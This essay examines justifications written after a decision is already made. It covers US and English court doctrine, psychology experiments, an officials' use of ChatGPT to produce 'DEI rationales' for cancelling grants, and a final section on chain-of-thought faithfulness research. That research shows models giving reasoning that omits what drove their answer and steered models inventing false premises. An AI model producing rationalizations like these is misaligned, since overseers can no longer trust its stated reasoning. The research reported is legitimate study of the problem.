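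Four justices disagreed with this part of the ruling. Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought the evidence showed at most that leaders in both departments wanted the question for various reasons. According to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the dissenters also warned that the ruling gave challengers a new way to attack government decisions. Justice Alito wrote separately that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons" (quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*).

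Part of this dispute is about what should matter legally. Alito's position resembles Gascón's view that we should mostly judge a justification on its own. Roberts replied that courts and the public can't scrutinize a decision if the official explanation has nothing to do with it.

Thomas's argument about the evidence is harder to answer. Ross's early interest shows that the Justice Department's request didn't start the project. But the request may still have mattered to him by March 2018, since people can come to have a second reason for something they already want to do. The evidence that the Justice Department cared little about the data makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

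The Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, which could have tried again with a better explanation. The administration gave up on the question the following month.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the federal government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January, chose which grants to cancel. Judge Colleen McMahon, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

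| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allows. |
| Following weeks | NEH staff rate the grants made since January 2021 as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. |
| 12 March | Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first meet the NEH's leaders. Fox has already made lists of "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Cavanaugh sends a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants". |
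| 13 March | The NEH sends them the staff ratings. |
| Between 13 March and 1 April | Fox uses ChatGPT to produce "DEI rationales" for grants that staff had marked "N/A". |
| 1 April | The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asks them to spare grants whose rationale shows no connection with DEI. They refuse. |
| 1–3 April | DOGE sends the termination notices. |
| 7 May 2026 | McMahon rules against the government. |

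Fox pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The words "at all" made a "Yes" easy to justify. He didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes." or "No.", explain briefly, and use fewer than 120 characters, so the verdict came before the explanation, as it did for Yudkowsky's clever arguer.

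Some of the results were strange. ChatGPT connected DEI with a Boston Symphony Orchestra grant to digitize recordings of old radio concerts, because the recordings shared "valuable cultural heritage". It also classed a project on ancient Roman laws as DEI because the project would help people understand Roman history. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred which answer Fox wanted and given it. But it answered "No" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, and "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans.

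The termination notices gave different reasons again. The version McMahon quotes doesn't mention DEI. It tells recipients that their grants no longer serve the agency's "needs and priorities", that the NEH is redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and that they have failed to comply with the terms of the grant. DOGE had not found that any particular recipient had broken the terms. McDonald's name was at the bottom, but he testified that he hadn't typed it.

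In court, the government argued that it was carrying out presidential orders and cutting spending, that McDonald had made the final decisions, and that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that the officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ruled that they had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, she ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters but not to pay the money immediately. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that evening that it wasn't yet clear whether the government would appeal.

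### Would a different answer have saved a grant?

McMahon's figures suggest that a "No" from ChatGPT rarely protected a grant, as it usually should have if ChatGPT's answers had decided which grants to end. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared about 40 from the Biden years. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried a DEI mark and about 420 didn't. Adding the 40 spared grants gives roughly 460 unmarked grants, of which DOGE cancelled about nine in ten.

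Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep. Marking a grant as DEI-related raised its chance of cancellation from roughly 90% to roughly 100%, though some marks may have come from the staff ratings rather than from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers seem to have made a difference in a few cases. For example, DOGE didn't mark the West Texas programme for termination.

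McDonald's email is more direct evidence. He wrote that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He was asking Fox and Cavanaugh to follow their own stated reason, and both refused. McMahon also noted that the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept because he read ChatGPT's rationale and disagreed with it.

McMahon says DOGE ended the 1,057 marked grants because of DEI, and on "that basis alone". But she also says officials flagged all the grants because they dated from the Biden administration. Both reasons may well have been genuine, and either could have been enough for most of the marked grants, like the two forces in *Price Waterhouse*.

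We also have to separate the policy from the sentences written to support it. The government didn't dispute that officials ended grants because they thought the grants were related to DEI, and the spreadsheets, with their "Yes / No DEI?" column, are good evidence of that. The spreadsheets are much weaker evidence that any particular grant was related to DEI, or that Fox had seen a connection before ChatGPT wrote one down. He did agree with the rationale for some grants, testifying that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

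### How far courts will look behind the file

American courts normally judge an agency by the explanation it gave at the time and by the *administrative record*, the documents that officials considered. They presume that officials acted properly. A judge can't reject a stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones, or because politics influenced the decision. Challengers can usually question officials about their thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", an exception that the Supreme Court recognised in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971).

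Who assembles the record therefore matters. In the NEH case, the government first produced 27 documents, with nothing about ChatGPT or how anyone had chosen the grants. After McMahon ruled that this wasn't the whole record, the government produced about 3,700 more. In the census case, the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. Roberts thought the trial judge had ordered testimony from officials too early, but that the added documents largely justified the order afterwards. A judge may therefore need evidence of bad faith before getting access to the best evidence of it.

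A court can more easily justify ordering the government to complete a record than going beyond the record itself, because asking for missing documents doesn't yet accuse anyone of lying. McMahon quoted the census ruling to explain why the government had to supply them. But she decided the case on constitutional grounds and on DOGE's lack of authority, not under the rules about contrived reasons, and she left the claims under ordinary administrative law undecided. The government had also practically admitted the motive she found unlawful, whereas in the census case it maintained that the Voting Rights Act was the real reason.

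Even with that evidence, McMahon didn't presume that the officials' missing messages on Signal, a messaging app, were damaging. The challengers had asked her to, but she refused because they hadn't proved that anyone deleted the messages to keep them out of the lawsuit.

A high bar protects officials from having to testify whenever somebody dislikes a policy, but it probably also lets careful officials get away with a contrived reason. Both cases depended on people who wrote candid emails or answered questions frankly. We can't use them to estimate how often a prior explanation is false, because we hear mainly about the explanations that were discredited.

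### Excuses prepared in advance

People also prepare excuses for themselves. In *Self-Serving Justifications* (2015), the psychologist Shaul Shalvi and colleagues distinguish justifications people find before doing something wrong from those they find afterwards. An excuse found afterwards helps to relieve guilt, while one found beforehand makes the act seem acceptable, so the person expects to feel less guilty and is more likely to go ahead.

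In a 2011 study, Shalvi and other colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Some people rolled only once, while others rolled several times but were supposed to report the first roll. Those who rolled several times reported higher numbers, roughly as if they had picked the best of three rolls. The best of three is a six about 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a single roll. Someone who rolled a two and then a six could tell themselves that they really had rolled a six.

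Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2015 review, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. She didn't co-author the 2011 experiments.

A 1979 experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues comes closer to the manager's case. People chose whether to sit beside a person wearing a leg brace or a person without one, and each seat faced a television. When both televisions showed the same film, most people sat beside the person with the brace. When the films differed, most people avoided that seat, whichever film was showing there. A preference for the other film gave them a respectable reason to sit elsewhere.

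Taking a reason away to see whether behavior changes isn't a conclusive test of whether it was the real one. People behaved differently when there was no choice of films, but that doesn't mean they had chosen their seats for the films. Someone may need an excuse to do something even though the excuse isn't why they want to do it. Ross's staff looked into whether he could add the census question without a request from another agency. If he wouldn't have gone ahead without one, the Justice Department's letter helped bring about the decision, even though its stated purpose wasn't his.

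A manager who dislikes an accent might reject applicants who have it only when they also have little experience. The manager would have interviewed the same applicant with ten years of experience, so "too little experience" passes the obvious test of whether more experience would have changed the decision. To expose the excuse, an investigator would also have to check how the manager treats applicants who have just as little experience but an accent the manager likes.

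### Signs that the decision came first

A reason written beforehand may not be the real one if people were working towards the result before the reason appeared anywhere. Ross was pressing his staff for a citizenship question months before the Justice Department wrote its letter, and Fox had a list of "Craziest Grants" before he had any rationales from ChatGPT. This is weak evidence by itself, since people often have a reason for some time before they write it down. It is stronger if early messages discuss the decision in detail but never mention the reason.

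A reason is more suspicious when it replaces another and the decision stays the same. Ross's policy director first approached agencies concerned with immigration and security, and the Voting Rights Act rationale came later. Lawyers can legitimately look for the best legal ground for a policy, as Roberts accepted. But if the manager writes "poor references" in one draft, then "salary too high", then "too little experience", the manager probably chose the last reason because the others didn't work.

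A reader can also check whether anyone looked for reasons against the decision as well as for it. Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate, so he went back over the ones staff had marked "N/A". Someone who simply distrusted the staff ratings would have checked the "high" ones too, and might have found some grants to save. A manager who rereads only the applications marked "interview" will end up with more rejections, even without misreading any CVs.

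Officials may also tell different people different things. Fox's spreadsheets were about DEI, while the notices to recipients were about priorities and compliance. On 31 March he had told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House, and called the message a "time pressure tactic". Some differences are innocent, because a short letter can't include everything in a file, but it is harder to explain a letter that leaves out the main reason and adds one that nobody had checked.

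The most informative sign is how officials or managers respond when someone shows that their stated reason doesn't apply or offers another way to satisfy it. The Census Bureau offered the Justice Department other ways to get its data, and McDonald pointed to grants that didn't fit the DEI rationale. In both cases the officials weren't interested. A manager who cared about experience should at least hesitate when a colleague shows that the applicant has ten years of it.

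A manager who decides alone, writes one short note the next day and never hears an objection leaves none of these signs. Their absence is reassuring only when several people took part in the decision and an investigator can read what they wrote to one another.

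## When should an explanation given later be accepted?

American courts usually judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, even if it has thought of better ones since. A court that held the manager to the same rule would not consider the second note, written a week after the rejection letter, though the note may be true.

### The *Chenery* rule

Lawyers call this the *Chenery* rule, after a dispute about a utility company. The company's officers and directors bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that the final plan would have turned into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC approved the plan only after the company agreed that the officers and directors would give up these shares at cost plus 4% interest. The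 SEC found no fraud, but said that under principles the courts had already laid down, people in positions of trust may not trade in this way, even honestly.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had relied on what it took to be a court-made rule against company directors trading in their company's stock during a reorganization. Justice Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, found that the courts had no such rule. The SEC's lawyers also argued that the agency's long experience justified a strict ban, because managers control so much of a reorganization. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC could have acted on grounds like these, but it hadn't, so the Court sent the case back. Justice Black, dissenting, thought the SEC had already been clear enough and saw little point in making it "use more words".

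In 1945 the SEC reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience and the purposes of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Jackson complained that the Court was deferring to the SEC's "accumulated experience in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted".

Nobody in the case accused the SEC of hiding its motives. As far as anyone could tell, it believed that the courts' rule applied, and it lost the first time because its real reason was legally wrong.

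In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the later explanation came only from lawyers. Under pressure from a union, trucking companies had refused to exchange freight with certain other carriers. The Interstate Commerce Commission could have ordered them to resume, but it licensed a new competitor instead and didn't explain the choice. Its lawyers later told the Supreme Court that an order wouldn't have worked. The Court replied that the Commission had never found this, and that judges may not accept "appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations". It added that the evidence didn't support the lawyers' claim.

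### Why exclude a reason that may be true?

One reason to reject a later explanation from an agency's lawyers is that it is poor evidence of why the agency acted. The lawyers usually had no part in the decision and have a professional duty to defend it. But this would only justify giving their explanation less weight, not excluding it, since juries routinely hear witnesses who have something to gain.

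Frankfurter's main justification was that the decision belonged to the agency. He noted that an appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment on a different legal ground, because it can work out the law for itself, but it can't supply a finding of fact that only a jury could make. Similarly, if Congress has left a policy choice to an agency, judges who uphold the agency's choice for a reason it never adopted are making the choice themselves. Kevin Stack, in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, connects the rule to the limits on how Congress may hand over its power, and likewise argues that it rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers.

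Suppose a firm's rules leave hiring entirely to the manager, and its lawyer defends a rejection by pointing to the applicant's thin experience. If a judge accepts this explanation, the lawyer and the judge, rather than the manager, have decided how much experience the job needs, even if they decided correctly.

The rule also protects the people affected by an agency's decision. An applicant who hears that the problem was "poor references" may spend a week collecting better ones. If the manager then switches to "too little experience", the applicant has wasted the week and has to start again, even if experience was the real reason. An agency that can't add reasons later also has a motive to think carefully before it decides. Tetlock found that expecting to explain a judgement can help at that stage.

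A court can exclude an agency's late reason without believing that it is false, so the exclusion is weak evidence of why the agency acted.

### The two DACA memoranda

The Supreme Court applied the rule to an agency head in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that let people who had come to the United States illegally as children apply for two years' protection from deportation and permission to work. About 700,000 people had used it.

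In September 2017 Attorney General Sessions advised Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, that DACA was unlawful. The next day she ended it, citing his letter and court rulings against a related programme. A district judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to provide a better one. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum that left Duke's decision in place and explained why she thought it sound.

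| What Nielsen wrote | Had Duke given this reason? |
|---|---|
| DACA was unlawful | Yes |
| Even if it was lawful, its legality was doubtful enough to avoid the risk | No |
| Congress, not the department, should grant relief to whole classes of people | No |
| Officials should decide case by case, and should send a message that the law applies to everyone | No |
| People's reliance on DACA did not outweigh these concerns | No, Duke hadn't discussed it |

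Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that the department could either explain Duke's original reasoning more fully or make a new decision and give whatever reasons it chose. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she could elaborate on Duke's reason but not add others. According to *A Missed Opportunity for the Constitution*, the Court found that most of what she wrote had little to do with Duke's reasoning.

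Without the reasons added later, Duke's decision to end DACA failed because she hadn't considered ending the work permits and other benefits while keeping the protection from deportation, or asked how far people had come to rely on the programme. Roberts stressed that everyone agreed the department *could* end DACA, and that the dispute was mainly about how it had done so.

Justice Kavanaugh thought the Court should have judged the decision by Nielsen's memorandum, which he considered a reasonable explanation, according to a Federalist Society summary. In his view, the rule against later explanations was meant to stop lawyers from inventing justifications in court, so it did not exclude a memorandum by the head of the department. The majority answered that a late reason is a problem because of its timing, whoever gives it. Benjamin Eidelson, who had co-written a brief against the government,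 defended that answer in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020).

Kavanaugh has a point about leaving decisions to the agency. Nielsen had the authority to end DACA, so a court that accepted her reasons wouldn't have been making policy itself. But her reasons are poor evidence of why Duke had acted nine months earlier. In July 2020 Duke told the *New York Times* that she had left policy reasons out of her memorandum because she didn't agree with them. If that is right, it would be a mistake to attribute all of Nielsen's reasons to Duke, even if Nielsen sincerely held them.

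### Elaborating an old reason or adding a new one

In the first half of 2026, three American appeals courts had to decide whether to accept an explanation written after a decision. In the D.C. Circuit's *Matthew McGough v. United States of America* (2026), a naval officer challenged his "other than honorable" discharge. A review board had decided that he deserved an honorable one, but a higher Navy authority overruled the board in a short decision in January 2023. McGough asked the authority to reconsider, and that April it refused and sent a longer memorandum. The judges agreed to read the memorandum because the Navy had said it was explaining the January decision, not reconsidering it, and had added no independent reasons.

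Nielsen had also said that she was leaving an earlier decision alone, so the difference was in what the later documents contained. The Navy's April memorandum discussed the testimony about the same alleged misconduct in more detail. McGough complained that in January the Navy had wrongly described one of the board's reasons as a finding of bias against him, but the judges called this immaterial because the April memorandum had corrected the error.

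The ruling determines what the court could read, but it doesn't prove the Navy had all the April details in mind in January. Someone who has already rejected an appeal can go back to the file and find more testimony for the same conclusion. An elaboration keeps to the original reason, but its author may still have worked out the supporting argument afterwards. The Supreme Court acknowledged this problem in *Overton Park* (1971), when it suggested that an official could prepare formal findings after a decision, but that a court would have to view them "critically".

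In *American Hospital Association v. Kennedy*, the First Circuit refused a late explanation because there was almost no earlier explanation for it to elaborate on. Since 1992, drug manufacturers had given discounts at the time of sale to hospitals that serve poor and rural patients. In July 2025 the government announced a pilot programme that would let nine manufacturers charge these hospitals the full price and refund the difference later. Many of the hospitals had less than eleven days' cash, and some said that the delay could force them to close.

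After the hospitals sued, the director of the government's Office of Pharmacy Affairs submitted a declaration to show that officials had considered these costs. The government argued that the declaration came from an officer with the authority to act. But the earlier documents contained almost no explanation of the change. The closest the government could find was a sentence acknowledging that rebates could "fundamentally shift" how the system had worked for 30 years. The court thought the declaration was probably an attempt to justify the programme after the fact. The January ruling was on an emergency request and didn't finally decide the case.

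In the Fifth Circuit's case, also from January, a doctor asked the Department of Health and Human Services to reconsider a damaging report in a national database. The department replied that he was "not eligible" for further review, but in court it said that it had examined his new evidence and found it insufficient. Oldham (2026), in *John Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, refused to accept the second account because the department had told the doctor none of this at the time. The department's own guidebook also indicated that he was eligible.

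The second account could still be true, because a clerk might have read the evidence, found it useless and then sent the wrong form letter. Under the *Chenery* rule, the court did not need to determine whether that had happened.

### Late reasons in English courts

English judges have more freedom to consider whether a late reason was the original one. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a man who had left Greece with his family asked a London council for housing, saying that relatives had harassed them there. The council wrote that it wasn't satisfied the harassment had happened, and treated him as having made himself homeless. After he went to court, a housing officer swore that the real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the story was true.

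The Court of Appeal refused to let the council replace its reason. Lord Justice Hutchison held that late evidence should generally clarify the original reasons and not fundamentally alter them. For example, he said a court might accept evidence that a typist had left out a word. The council also had a statutory duty to give its reasons with the decision, so that applicants could tell whether they had grounds for a challenge.

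Where no statute makes reasons part of the decision, judges often use a list of questions from *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001). They ask whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, whether it is clear that the whole committee held them at the time, and whether there is a real risk that somebody composed them later to support the decision. Judges also consider how long the delay was and what prompted the explanation. Reasons that first appear after a lawsuit has begun deserve particular suspicion, but judges can be more tolerant of letters in which the two sides try to clarify what a decision meant.

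The manager's second note would meet the criteria on this list fairly well. The manager wrote it within hours of a polite question from the applicant, before any lawsuit, and it was consistent with the first note. It would meet them much less well if the manager had written "poor references" in the first note.

For finding the real reason, the questions in *Nash* are more useful than the American test. An American judge compares two documents to see whether the later one contains a new reason. But a reason that first appears in the later document may still be what the decision-maker was thinking at the time, and the questions in *Nash* address that thinking directly.

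### When an employer changes its story

Under American employment law, an employer can put its latest explanation to the jury, but the jury may also hear the earlier ones and draw its own conclusions. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), a company had given different justifications at different times for not hiring an applicant, and the Fourth Circuit held that the change was itself evidence of pretext.

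Replacing one explanation with another suggests that the first was no longer convincing. But people who never knew why they acted may give different answers on different days without lying, and some changes only add detail. For example, a personnel office might tell every rejected applicant that "we found a better fit", and the manager might later testify that one applicant had too little experience. That is much less suspicious than changing the reason from "salary too high" to "too little experience" after the applicant shows that the salary was within the budget.

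Rejecting every explanation doesn't necessarily reveal the real reason. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge found that the employer's stated reasons for firing a Black supervisor were not the real ones, but wasn't persuaded that the real reason was race. The Supreme Court held that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer's reasons may find discrimination but doesn't have to.

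Courts reject a reason given later if the employer didn't know about it when it acted. A Nashville newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon at 62, and she sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, the newspaper learned that she had copied confidential documents and said it would have fired her for that. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this couldn't have been the motive, because the newspaper hadn't known about the copying when it dismissed her. The discovery could still reduce what she recovered.

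### Is a blanket ban a mistake?

Richard Murphy argues in *Chenery Unmasked* (2012) that the *Chenery* rule goes too far. He says that courts have resorted to "cheating" on the rule because it makes no exception for late reasons, which are sometimes sensible, and that this has confused the law. Judges made the rule to encourage responsible decisions and save their own time. Murphy thinks the Constitution doesn't require it, so judges could replace it with a flexible test of whether it is reasonable to consider a particular late explanation.

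The appeals judge Patricia Wald, quoted at the start of *Chenery unmasked*, said that if she relaxed any part of the law on agency reasoning, it would be the ban on accepting a lawyer's later explanation. The ban applies even when that explanation would win the case and everyone knows the agency would gladly adopt it. The original case supports her, since the SEC made its first order in 1941 and won in 1947 with the same result.

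The *Chenery* rule may also encourage agencies to write too much. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, describe a 2023 SEC rule with 179 pages of justification and responses to comments. The Fifth Circuit still found the analysis inadequate. In studies that Phillips and Moffa cite, courts rejected roughly a third to nearly half of the challenged agency decisions, and longer explanations didn't make rules significantly more likely to survive. The decisions failed for various reasons, so the figures don't measure the effect of *Chenery* alone. But they suggest that an official explanation written before the action may also be a defence against an expected lawsuit.

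The Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* describes a debate in which Thomas Merrill pointed out that the Chenery rule leads to more reversals, while Ronald Levin defended it as a limit on agency power. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that the justices all apparently agreed on the rule in a 2023 banking case. It argues that if the law expects agencies to reason before they act, judges have to look at the reasons the agencies actually gave.

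Sending a case back can also change the outcome. The administration had already dropped the census question, and after *Regents* it left office in January 2021 without completing a new rescission of DACA. Officials who have to decide again may find that circumstances have changed, or that they can't defend the decision in public.

Murphy seems right that some late reasons would do no harm, such as a correction that both sides accept. But a judge applying his flexible test would have to decide which explanations are harmless, and the agency would know far more than the judge about how it reached its decision. Such a blunt rule is easier to defend in a court that reviews thousands of decisions than in an inquiry into one manager's motives.

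### What can support a late explanation

Outside a courtroom, people can give a late explanation some weight without fully accepting it. In the earlier illustration, the manager's late note raised the probability that its reason was genuine only from 50% to about 53%. Further evidence can raise that figure, provided the manager couldn't have created or chosen that evidence to suit the note. The probabilities in this table are also illustrative.

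| What an investigator finds besides the late note | Chance if the reason is genuine | Chance if it is not | Probability that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message from before the decision that worries about the thin CV | 0.4 | 0.1 | 82% |
| No such message | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43% |
| The manager rejected an equally inexperienced applicant whose accent the manager likes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 72% |
| The manager interviewed that applicant | 0.1 | 0.6 | 16% |

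A trace of the reason from before the decision is the strongest support for a later explanation. Its absence counts more against an agency whose staff spend months exchanging drafts than against a manager who rarely writes anything down. If nine in ten agencies with a genuine reason would have left some sign of it, finding none lowers the 43% in the table to 11%. The lack of any sign is a large part of why the drug-pricing declaration was hard to believe.

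Phillips and Moffa propose that courts should let agencies use internal memoranda, emails and even affidavits to show what they were thinking when they made a decision. Emails from before the decision would often be better evidence than an official explanation polished for a lawsuit. Affidavits written afterwards have the usual weaknesses of late explanations. An agency could also select only the emails that help its case, so the other side would need access to the rest. And an email from a junior analyst shows what the analyst thought, which may not have influenced the person who signed the order.

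How a manager treated similar cases can support a reason given later, even if nobody wrote anything down. A single exception can count more against the reason than a single consistent case counts for it, as the last two rows of the table show, because a manager who really applied the rule would seldom break it. But the manager may have had a good reason for the exception, such as that the candidate had trained with the firm.

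An explanation is also more credible if it damages the person who gives it. In the drug-pricing case, the government's lawyers conceded that the government was "currently examining" the hospitals' administrative costs. The judges used this late admission against the government, although they wouldn't rely on the late declaration that helped it. Wilbur Ross's late memo about the census was credible where it admitted his early interest in the question, which undermined his account of a request from the Justice Department.

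An admission can be a pretext if it hides something worse. A manager facing a discrimination claim might admit to reading only the first page of the application. Reading so little is embarrassing but legal, and admitting it would help the manager's case. An investigator therefore has to ask what the manager could lose in that dispute by admitting it.

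## Does a language model's written reasoning come before its answer?

Researchers can partly check whether a language model's answer came before its written reasoning, because they can record the numbers it computes while it reads a question and writes a reply. Nobody can look inside the manager's head in this way to find out whether Monday's decision came before Tuesday's reason.

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before their final answer. The model then produces the answer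 from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer.

A language model has processed the whole question before it writes the first word of reasoning. If the question is easy, the model's activations may already determine the answer. In that case, the model writes its reasoning after the answer is settled, even though the reasoning appears first in the text. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Reasoning that appears before the answer isn't necessarily faithful.

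### Where the doubt came from

Two studies from 2023 raised this question. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong. The models wrote plausible reasoning for choosing (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern, much as the shoppers in the stockings study never mentioned position.

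In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks and rarely on others, and larger models sometimes gave the same answer whatever the reasoning contained.

It is sometimes better for a model to ignore its written reasoning. If somebody changes its working to "7 × 8 = 54" and the model still answers 56, that answer is more useful than 54, but the written steps no longer explain it.

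### Reading the answer before the reasoning

These experiments altered the text and checked whether the answer changed. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at the activations instead. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The models answered four kinds of question, each with two possible answers. One kind asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. Another described the order of three objects and asked whether a statement about them followed.

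Each of the 500 prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning. They then let the model finish its replies and subtracted the average activations for the questions it answered "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". The result was a direction in activation space, which they used as a *probe*. The more closely the activations for a new question pointed in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes".

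They tested the probe on 500 other questions and scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" above a random one it answers "no". Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

| Task | Probe score before any reasoning (range over five models) | Average accuracy without and with reasoning | Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answers that changed when false reasoning replaced it |
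|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78%, 80% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 86%, 86% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 72%, 82% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69%, 78% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. But a choice can be predictable before it is made. For example, anyone who sees "iPhone" in a sentence about Iwo Jima can guess what the model will say. When the researchers looked for the words closest to each probe's direction, they found mostly noise and some general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They conclude that the probes probably detect concepts that determine the answer in context, rather than a separate record of the answer. In the manager's case, the equivalent would be finding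 that the manager had registered the two years on the CV as "too junior", which would normally lead to a rejection.

### A leaning or a decision?

The last two columns of the table come from a version of Lanham's test. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct replies for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. So the models rarely needed their written reasoning to reach the same answer.

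The researchers also had GPT-5 rewrite the reasoning, with as few changes as possible, so that it pointed to the wrong answer. More than half of each model's answers on anachronisms then changed. The probe had been nearly perfect on these same questions, and the dots had made little difference.

So the model often had a tentative answer before it began to reason, like the "no?" that the manager pencils on an application and might still rub out. In normal use the model writes its own reasoning and presumably seldom writes anything that would overturn the answer it leans towards, so the reasoning could change the answer but usually doesn't.

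Replacing the reasoning with dots doesn't show when the model reached its answer. In logical deduction, the probe was fairly weak, yet few answers changed, so the model may have worked out the answer only when it had to give one. The prompt also still contained four worked examples with their reasoning, which the researchers think probably made the questions easier.

### Pushing the model towards the wrong answer

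Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe's direction affects answers by adding it to the activations while the model wrote its reply, a technique called *steering*. They used questions the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the other answer. For comparison, they steered it equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing in a random direction for every model and task. Random pushes also changed some answers, because a strong enough push in any direction damages the model's reasoning, and a model that guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected less.

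Some of the steered models invented facts to fit the new answer. When the researchers pushed a model towards calling a statement about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that he was a basketball player. Another model had said that telling on people was not appropriate. After a push towards "yes", it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, called it commendable and changed its answer. Like the split-brain patient's story about the chicken shed, these false premises fit a choice that had a different cause.

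Other replies stated the facts correctly and then gave answers that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In these cases the wrong answer didn't come from anything in the written reasoning.

Replies with false premises that supported the wrong conclusion were less common than these examples suggest. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to classify the replies and rechecked a random sample of 200. In the first round, it classified 47 of the 200 as this kind, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The second round gave the same classification 81.5% of the time.

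The steering experiment has a larger weakness as evidence of when the model decided. The researchers steered the model throughout its reply, including at the words that gave the answer, so the steering may have made one answer more likely at the end without changing any earlier belief. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer. Their experiment shows that the direction they found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer was normally fixed before the reasoning began.

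### Questions that need the written steps

A model can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next, because it has a fixed number of layers. It can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and using it in later steps. For example, suppose Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, Mel finished above Ada, and the question is whether Ada won. If the model first writes "Mel, Ada, Mya" and then reads the answer off that list, the list is part of what produced the answer.

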